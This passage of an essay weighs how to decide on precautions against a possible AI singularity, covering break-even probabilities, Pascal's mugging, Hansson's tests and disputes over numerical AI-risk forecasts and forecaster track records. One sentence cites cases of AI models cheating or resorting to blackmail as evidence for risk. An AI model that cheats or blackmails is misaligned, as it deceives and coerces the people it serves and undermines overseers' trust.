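In its simplest form, the calculation behind her reply is:

act if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss the precaution would prevent if the disaster happened, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a singularity that went wrong would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and a precaution that would prevent all of it costs $100 billion. The precaution is worth taking if the probability is above one in a thousand, so someone who estimates it at 1% should pay for the precaution, but someone who estimates it at one in a million shouldn't.

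A speaker who says only that the disaster might happen has said that its probability, *p*, is above zero. The expected loss, *p* × *L*, is then also above zero, but that is enough to justify a precaution only if the precaution is free. If it costs anything, *p* could be too small to make it worthwhile, however large the loss, as long as the loss is finite. Roache is right that a severe outcome can merit preparation even when it is unlikely, but judging whether it does requires a rough estimate of its probability.

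To decide whether to act, people only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, which is the cost divided by the loss, rather than estimate it exactly. In the example, they would have to be confident that the chance of disaster is greater than one in a thousand, which is a much easier judgement than choosing between 3% and 4%. It is a separate question whether anyone's estimate for a singularity is good enough to base public policy on.

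*L* counts only the loss that the precaution would avert, so it also depends on how likely the precaution is to work. If the $100 billion measure had a one-in-twenty chance of working, it would avert $5 trillion on average, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.1% to 2%. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, ask how anyone could know which precautions are most effective without some understanding of the causes. This is a problem for people who want to prevent a singularity from going wrong but can say very little about how it would happen.

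Some defenders of precaution prefer a rule that doesn't use probabilities. The best-known such rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this can't be right in general. Suppose one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90.

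The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. A singularity may meet the first and third conditions, but people who hope that AI will cure their illnesses care a great deal about the gains they would give up. Saying that something might happen also doesn't show that the threat is realistic, so the rule still requires some evidence about how believable the danger is.

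### The opposite possibility

Even when people agree to act on mere possibilities, they may not know which ones to act on. Turner and Hartzell describe an argument by the philosopher Neil Manson against what he called the catastrophe principle, that people should take precautions whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager answer that God might instead punish those who believe out of self-interest. Manson likewise objected that any precaution might lead to catastrophe. For instance, if governments banned advanced AI to prevent a disastrous singularity, they might give up the only machine that could have stopped a later pandemic.

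The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson turned this objection into a method. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B would be bad, so people shouldn't do A. In the positive version, B would be good, so they should. Both are common in debates about the singularity. One person says companies must not build superintelligence because it could wipe us out, and another says they must because it could end disease.

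Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Someone may object to a technology because it could lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it could also lead to implants that give disabled people back control of their bodies. The test of alternative causes is whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Critics worried that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful new technology might do that, including those that would be funded instead. The argument that we should build superintelligence because it could provide cheap desalination also fails this test, unless someone can explain why other technologies are less likely to provide it.

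Failing a test doesn't turn an argument into a good one for the opposite conclusion. Hansson notes that if the two effects are equally urgent, they cancel out. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, and against choosing those that suit a view one already holds.

To pass the tests, people have to give a reason to take one possibility more seriously than its opposite. Hansson illustrates this with a smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill and answers that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can kill too. The other person then says that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, which is a reason to worry more about cigarettes than about those foods. People who fear superintelligence can likewise cite cases in which AI models have cheated or resorted to blackmail. This may be weak evidence, but it is more than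 a possibility, and a critic has to answer it with evidence about AI models rather than with another possibility.

Hansson doesn't think mere possibility arguments are always bad. For example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, because doing so loses him nothing of value and could not lead to a comparable disaster. Stopping AI research would be different, because both sides can point to large possible losses.

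In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), Hansson later built the tests into a longer procedure. It starts with looking for possibilities that point in different directions and having scientists refute some of them or make them more specific. After the two tests, people should judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by how novel they are, whether their effects have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems. Finally, they should look for a course of action that they could defend in retrospect. A singularity would rank very high for seriousness, since it would be new and its effects might have no limits. But that doesn't make it more likely, so the scientific check has to come first.

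### Pascal's mugging

Someone may accept that "might" alone isn't enough reason to act, but then supply a tiny probability and claim that the stakes are large enough to make up for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) shows where this reasoning can lead. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is too long to write out with all the atoms in the universe, but a few symbols can define it. So if people give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, as Yudkowsky supposes, making the threat vastly worse hardly makes it less probable, and the expected loss from refusing is far above five dollars.

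Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, saying there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks the mugger is even less likely to pay that much. So the mugger claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true and that the mugger will deliver. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one to him, so he hands it over.

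Hardly anyone thinks he should have done so, but philosophers disagree about where he went wrong.

One answer, the symmetry objection again, is that opposite possibilities cancel out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the mugger might just as well kill people because he was paid. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause countless deaths if our universe is a simulation with odd programming, yet nobody avoids typing it. But the objection works only if the two probabilities cancel exactly. Another commenter replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and when enough lives are at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs everything else.

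Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested that the probability should fall in proportion to the number of people the mugger claims to control, because very few people can ever decide the fate of so many others. If the mugger multiplies the number of victims by a thousand, the listener divides the probability by a thousand, and the expected loss stays the same. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this could penalise a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to deserve attention. The objection matters for the singularity because, if one is coming, the people alive now may really have unusual influence over everyone who lives later.

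A third answer is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Bostrom's Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he thought that no outcome could be worth more than a billion happy days, the mugger's best offer would be worth only a ten-millionth of a day. A fourth is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. This blocks the mugging, but risks that are each small enough to ignore can still add up. With a threshold just above one in a million, someone could ignore 10,000 independent one-in-a-million threats, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1%.

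These last two answers run into a more general problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory tells people to give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory lets them pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories let someone rank A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C. Bostrom's Pascal is reckless. Someone who rounds small probabilities down to zero may be timid. Kosonen (2022) examines how such a person could also be exposed to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

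Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, instead has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Someone who comes up with "1 in 10 quadrillion" in a dark alley can't know whether the figure should be a million times smaller. Russell then considers how far this advice would help Pascal plan against later muggings.

None of these answers is generally accepted, but people can refuse the mugger without choosing one. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. Although he is one of the most prominent people to warn about superintelligence, he has told others who worry about extinction not to argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

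Is preparing for a singularity like paying the mugger? The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which few people consider irrational just because one vote rarely matters. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $1 billion to the public, the vote is worth $100 on average. The vote is very unlikely to matter, even though the election is certain to take place. Similarly, one researcher may have little chance of preventing an AI disaster even if the disaster is fairly likely.

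The comparison holds only if there is good reason to think the disaster is fairly likely. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. He assigns realistic but minute probabilities to the ways everyday actions might affect humanity. So even a real danger can lead to a mugging if the proposed action is unlikely enough to affect it. But according to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. Someone who says only that nobody can rule out a disastrous singularity, and that the stakes are astronomical, is arguing as the mugger does, while someone who gives it a 10% chance isn't relying on a tiny probability.

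### Investigating, taking cheap precautions and paying a high price

How much support a possibility needs depends on what someone wants to do about it. Investigating it requires the least support. It takes a question that researchers can make progress on and an answer that could change somebody's decision. The symmetry objection doesn't count against investigating, because an inquiry can turn out either way. Even Nordmann supported investigation. *Against nanoethics*, a blogger's account of meeting him, lists his recommendation that historians and statisticians critically assess Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. But researchers' time is limited, so there should be some reason to study this possibility before others. High stakes can be such a reason, as can a plausible mechanism like the one Good described.

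Cheap precautions require more than that, because they still cost money and can have side effects. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. By "plausible" he means that there are scientific arguments for the threat, for example from analogy or precedent, even if nobody can give a probability. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments likewise agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for delaying "cost-effective" measures.

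A precaution is easier to justify if it would be useful anyway. For example, a government might require AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do and how the companies supervise it. Regulators and investors would benefit from this information even if a singularity never happens, so the requirement could be worth adopting even if the probability of one is very low. Policymakers should still apply Hansson's tests, since a rule that seems to impose little burden might shift the work to less careful developers.

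Justifying a measure with large costs requires evidence that it would work and an estimate of the disaster's probability, or at least good grounds for thinking that the probability is above the break-even point. Suppose that halting advanced AI research for many years would cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and have a one-in-two chance of preventing a $100 trillion disaster. If the disaster were otherwise coming, the halt would avert $50 trillion in losses on average, so the disaster would have to be more than 20% likely for the halt to be worth it. If extinction is a thousand times worse than that disaster, the break-even point falls to 0.02%. A halt is then much easier to justify, but the decision depends on whether anyone can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

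The halt may also create dangers. If it lowered the chance of one disaster by ten percentage points but raised the chance of an equally bad one by four, its net benefit would be only six points.

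## Whether replacing "might" with a probability helps

Whether an expensive precaution is worth taking can depend on how probable the disaster is, and "might" doesn't specify that. One remedy is to ask forecasters for a probability. Critics object that for something like a singularity, the number would still be a guess but would look like a measurement.

### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of working. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

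In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much this kind of vagueness reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages in answer to 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues then made the answers vaguer and checked how much worse the Brier scores became.

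They imitated "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" by dividing the probability scale into three equal parts and moving every forecast to the middle of its part, so 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They imitated phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that something is more likely than not, by dividing the scale in two. They also tried the official seven-step scale of American intelligence agencies, which runs from "remote" to "almost certain".

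| Forecasters | Average Brier score in percentages | Average loss, seven official phrases | Average loss, three levels | Average loss, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (each year's top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, but their average losses look so extreme partly because their original scores were so low (lower is better). A superforecaster who gave a 1% chance to an event that didn't happen scored 0.0001, and moving that forecast to 25% makes the score 625 times as high. Their median losses were 55% with three levels and 142% with two.

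For the volunteers as a whole, though, using the seven official phrases instead of percentages reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Most of the benefit came from a shared scale with fixed meanings, and percentages added only a little. A bare "might" is much vaguer than anything in the table. It excludes only 0 and 1, so the same method would move every forecast to 50% and give a Brier score of 0.25 on every question.

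The evidence for precision is also mixed at the low end of the scale, where many singularity forecasts lie. When Friedman and colleagues moved all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters' Brier scores became 86% worse on average. For the volunteers as a whole, the average score became 3.4% worse but the median improved slightly, and under the logarithmic score both the average and the median improved. Some people who said 1% or 2% had presumably been too sure. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

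The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside easy last-minute forecasts, split the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they were made, and found broadly the same pattern in each. They warn that the data can't show what happens with forecasts several years ahead, and the end of 2045 is about ninety times further off than 76 days. The organisers also worded each question so that people could agree afterwards on what had happened, and the volunteers soon learned how they had done, which gave them a kind of practice nobody has had with singularities. So the study is good evidence against the view that human affairs are too complicated for anything but vague words, but it doesn't show that a probability for a singularity would contain any information.

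### Numbers without grounds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity or to help companies. But they think a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to those people, and that a forecaster's hunch is not a justification. Most of this applies to singularity forecasts too, since they consider the development of superintelligent AI one of the two greatest uncertainties, along with whether people would lose control of it.

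Most estimates of risk rely on a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's accidents from the records of other drivers. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these reveals anything about superintelligence.

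The probability can depend heavily on how far back the forecaster starts counting. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, something that hasn't happened in *n* years has a chance of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) of happening in the next *m* years. There have been about 76 years of commercial computing without a singularity, which gives a chance of 19 ÷ 96, or 20%, by the end of 2045. Counting 5,000 years of recorded history instead gives 19 ÷ 5,020, or 0.4%. The rule doesn't determine which period to use. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly argues that disasters that have never happened have no single correct probability, because the answer depends on the framework one starts from.

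A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare large ones are. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

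Splitting the question into parts doesn't supply a theory either. Some philosophers estimate the risk of catastrophe by listing the ways humanity might survive and estimating how likely each is to fail. As Dung points out in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, an incomplete list can make the risk look too high. If there are four ways to survive and each has an independent one-half chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. Including an overlooked fifth way with the same independent chance of failing would halve that.

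That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, high estimates by AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates by superforecasters. The same people can also give very different answers depending on how they are asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in …". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. People whose answers change this much probably have no settled credence.

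Narayanan and Kapoor worry that policymakers will assume such figures come from a method and will also misread them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts put numbers on vague fears, and officials who read those numbers come away with only a vague fear again.

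The criticism of the grounds for these numbers is strong, but it applies equally to estimates in words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident about what would raise it.

They have kept this position. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, repeats that probabilities of AI risk lack foundations. It recommends measures that would help however AI develops, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring accident reports. Their guide to their own work, *At a glance*, still lists the 2024 argument among its foundational essays.

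But they have become more interested in the possibility itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their general outlook "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards this. Narayanan also makes predictions of his own. In a 2026 note, he predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, there would be no sudden break. He doesn't give a probability, so readers can't tell how surprised he would be to be wrong.

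### The case for guessing in numbers

Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that people who avoid numbers are still estimating. When someone calls a risk "negligible", listeners have to guess whether that means 1% or one in a million.

The defenders also point out that AI isn't the only serious risk without a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments have to judge how likely another nuclear war is. James Acton, an expert on nuclear policy, compared this to forecasting a modern American presidential election from the results of elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. He still thought estimating the odds was worth trying, because it makes people ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change them.

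Their best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the weeks beforehand, one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably" wouldn't attack, President Biden called an attack "a distinct possibility", and another outlet's headline ruled it out. It is hard to tell from these statements whether the danger was growing. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February.

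Readers could follow the forecasters' changing opinion from week to week, which they couldn't have done with "might". The case is weaker evidence that such forecasts are accurate, because it is one success that somebody picked out afterwards. The forecasters also had reports of troop movements to work from, and the answer came within weeks. Estimates of a singularity could rise and fall with the forecasters' mood for years, and nobody could distinguish those changes from learning.

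The defenders suggest checking forecasters against shorter-term questions about AI. Someone who has been repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they predict that AI will have little effect. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and think that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others, but they doubt that it is evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

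### A hundred million forecasts, or a thousand

Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason for distrusting track records is that they think a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They support this with a thought experiment.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports it exactly, but G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a true chance of 0.2%. People do behave like G. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to give less than a 5% chance to a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

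F is clearly the better forecaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε. On those events, F's expected logarithmic score is better by about ε/4, or 0.0025, so the average gap over all events is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Individual scores vary by far more than this because of luck, and averaging out the luck takes hundreds of millions of forecasts.

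Nearly all of that luck comes from events with a probability above 1%, on which F and G would agree. It makes the two hard to compare only because Narayanan and Kapoor have them predict different sets of events, so F may get an unlucky set and G a lucky one. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them however the events turn out, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

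On a shared question with a true probability *p* below ε, F's lead under the logarithmic score changes by:

- ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − ε)] if the event doesn't happen, which is a gain of at most 0.01 or so;
- ln(*p* ÷ ε) if the event happens, which is a loss and can be large.

Averaged over every *p* from 0 to ε, the expected gain and the variance are both about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of all the questions are of this kind, so both are about ε²/4 per question over the whole set.

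After *N* shared questions, F's expected lead is *N*ε²/4, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, F needs an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations:

*N*ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N*ε²/4)

*N* = 4 × 1.645² ÷ ε² ≈ 10.8 ÷ ε²

With ε = 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, every question contributes and the number falls to 10.8 ÷ ε, or about 1,080. For the Brier score, the same steps give 8.1 ÷ ε² in the first case and 8.1 ÷ ε in the second.

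| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | About a hundred million | About a trillion |
| Shared, with any probability | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Shared, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The shared-question figures are slightly too low because they assume that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A closer calculation for the logarithmic score gives roughly 1,400 questions below 1%, or 140,000 of all kinds. A large tournament could still ask 1,400 questions about unlikely events, so "undetectable" is much too strong.

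Bigger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. Suppose the two gave those same probabilities to each of 300 independent events that people could check. If none happened, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 in favour of the second forecaster. If exactly one happened, it would be about 500 in favour of the first.

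Real tournaments would need more questions than the thought experiment, because real forecasters also make different mistakes about more likely events, and many outcomes depend on one another. The number needed also grows as the probabilities shrink. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million, organisers would need about eleven million questions about even rarer events. So there is still no practical way to check whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk.

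Sharing questions also doesn't provide a reference class. A forecaster could be excellent at estimating the chances of coups, earthquakes and stock market crashes and still not know how likely superintelligence is. This is now the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against track records. It is the only part that matters for someone like Chalmers, who put the probability of human-level AI this century at over one-half, because the problem with tiny probabilities doesn't apply to a forecast that high.

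They also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Since the logarithmic penalty for a mistaken zero is unlimited, a person with only a rough idea of the risk has a reason to choose the higher end of the range. They specify in a footnote that the best strategy is to report the mean. Someone who finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible should report 0.505%, which is much closer to 1% on a logarithmic scale. But reporting the mean isn't really exaggeration, because it is the right number to use when comparing expected losses with costs.

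### Ranges, and how far an estimate would move

A forecaster who can't decide between 1% and 0.01% may prefer to report the whole range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Reporting a range is more candid than giving a single figure, and it is sometimes enough for a decision. This range is enough to justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above one in a million, and to reject one worth taking only above 5%. But the $100 billion precaution in the earlier example was worth taking above 0.1%, which falls inside the range, so the forecaster would have to say more to settle whether to take it.

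For a single decision, a range may add nothing. Friedman and colleagues note that a probability equally likely to lie anywhere from 45% to 55% has the same expected value as 50%. Readers may also not know what a range describes. "Between 1% and 20%" could mean that experts disagree by that much, that different models produce those figures, or that the forecaster expects their estimate to fall in that range after more research.

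Ranges are also hard to grade. If a singularity comes, someone who said 1–20% could have a Brier score anywhere from 0.64 to 0.98, and will tend to remember leaning towards 20%. A range from just above 0% to just below 100% means the same as "might". Forecasters who want to give a range can solve the grading problem by also naming a single figure to be graded on.

It is often more useful to say what would change the estimate, and by how much. An estimate is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. When Anna and Ben both gave a red ball a 10% chance, Ben's estimate was more resilient because he had already seen 100 draws. If each had said how much drawing a few red balls would change their estimate, listeners could have known whose was more resilient. Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have likewise proposed that analysts report three things besides a probability: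 how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

Stating the possible changes also lets others check whether a forecaster's opinions fit together. For any future event E that the forecaster expects to learn about:

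credence now = (chance of E × credence if E happens) + (chance of no E × credence if it doesn't)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a singularity by 2045 at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that by 2030 an AI company will do all its research without people, and says that if that happened she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These three numbers are inconsistent, because the chance of that milestone followed by a singularity is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times her total. She has to raise her current estimate, lower the chance she gives the milestone, or plan to raise her estimate by less if it happens.

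A believer can make the opposite mistake. Suppose he gives a singularity a 10% chance, thinks the same milestone is 80% likely by 2030, and would raise his estimate to 12% if it came. He must then lower his estimate to 2% if 2030 passes without it. If he says that a miss would barely change his estimate, he is counting the milestone as evidence for his view while ignoring the evidence against it if the milestone fails to arrive.

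Neither check requires knowing the true probability of a singularity. The checks also led both people to give odds on what will happen by 2030, and those odds can be tested well before 2045.

### What changes when "might" becomes "10%"

Two people who both say that a singularity might happen can't tell whether they disagree. If one says 10% and the other 0.1%, they can look for the step in the argument where they disagree, such as whether improvements in AI will keep getting easier.

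A forecaster who gives a number or a date also has something to revise. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly updates its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group listed its reasons, including a newer version of METR's measurements and results for newly tested models. Critics can dispute those reasons and ask whether they justify a shift of more than a year. If he had said only that such a company "might" exist soon, he wouldn't have had to change his forecast in response to the new measurements.

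Later readers can also grade a dated probability, especially if the forecaster has given many others.

However, a number can't make a vague event clear. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who read only the headline might have thought the forecasters were nearly certain of something much more important.

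Stating a probability also gives no one a reason to believe it. Someone who would have said "10%" whatever the facts were has provided no more evidence than an enthusiast who says "might" about every new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask forecasters to publish the evidence and process behind their figures, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. For a singularity, forecasters would need to say which past cases they counted, how much harder they expect each improvement in AI to be than the last, and what evidence would change their minds.

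## Judging forecasters by the claims that can be checked

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2045 yet, but people who forecast a singularity usually make claims about nearer dates too, and many of those dates have passed. However, the nearer claims are often worded as loosely as the singularity forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast that contains no numbers

Stratfor, a company that sells political analysis, predicted in 2006 that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining a state assembly, and that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "backing down". A reader can't tell how probable "a fair chance" is, or what would count as backing down. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, graded sentences like these in four steps:

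1. They listed every event that a document forecast, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out forecasts that depended on an "if".
2. Several readers studied the document and wrote down the probability they thought it conveyed for each event, whatever they believed themselves. The researchers averaged the answers.
3. Other people, who had seen neither the document nor the probabilities, looked into whether each event had happened. They could answer that they didn't know.
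4. The researchers scored the averaged probabilities as if the forecaster had stated them.

They tried this on 14 documents about the Middle East, Africa and terrorism: nine from Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified American intelligence estimates. These three events come from a 2007 estimate on Iraq:

| Forecast event | Readers' probabilities | Average | Raters' answers | Absolute error |
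|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria will give exiled Iraqi Baathists a safe haven | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes, no | Not scored |

The documents contained 237 forecast events. Raters settled 187 of them, of which 115 had happened and 72 hadn't. An event counted as settled if one rater gave a definite answer and the other didn't disagree. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

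The inferred probabilities look well calibrated but inaccurate. The average gap between them and the frequency of events was 0.11. Lehner and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 0.15 for experts who stated their own probabilities in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier studies. But the mean absolute error was 0.356, and answering 50% every time would give 0.5.

The two measures disagree because absolute error compares each probability with a single outcome, which is always 0 or 1, while calibration compares it with how often similar events happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to each of 100 events and 75 happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but is off by 0.25 on each of the 75 that happened and by 0.75 on each of the 25 that didn't, so the mean absolute error is 0.375. Lehner and colleagues think the documents' authors were in this position. They had left out the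 easy calls and written mostly about things they expected to happen, so 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 70% and 90%.

Absolute error also penalizes honest hedging. A forecaster who believes an event is 75% likely could cut the expected error from 0.375 to 0.25 by forecasting 100%. The Brier score doesn't reward this exaggeration, so it is better for grading forecasters who hedge.

Readers assigned most of the probabilities years after the events, so they may have been influenced by knowing what happened. For three documents from 2011, they assigned the probabilities beforehand, and calibration was about the same. This is reassuring, but three documents is a small sample.

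The method is harder to apply to writing about the singularity because it discards conditional forecasts, which would remove everything Chalmers predicted. A bare "might" is also a problem. If readers take it to mean about 50%, as Norwegian students did with "possible", the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster could fairly object that they never meant 50%, but readers had only the words to go on, and inferring the probability from those words stops forecasters from deciding afterwards what they meant. Lehner and colleagues expect that forecasters will otherwise remember "a fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did.

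### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure falls to 78%. A popular article cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions in support of the claim, but an outside grader who checked the list found that only 7% were accurate. The two sets of predictions may not match, so stricter grading may not explain the whole gap. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, and they were also much harsher than Kurzweil.

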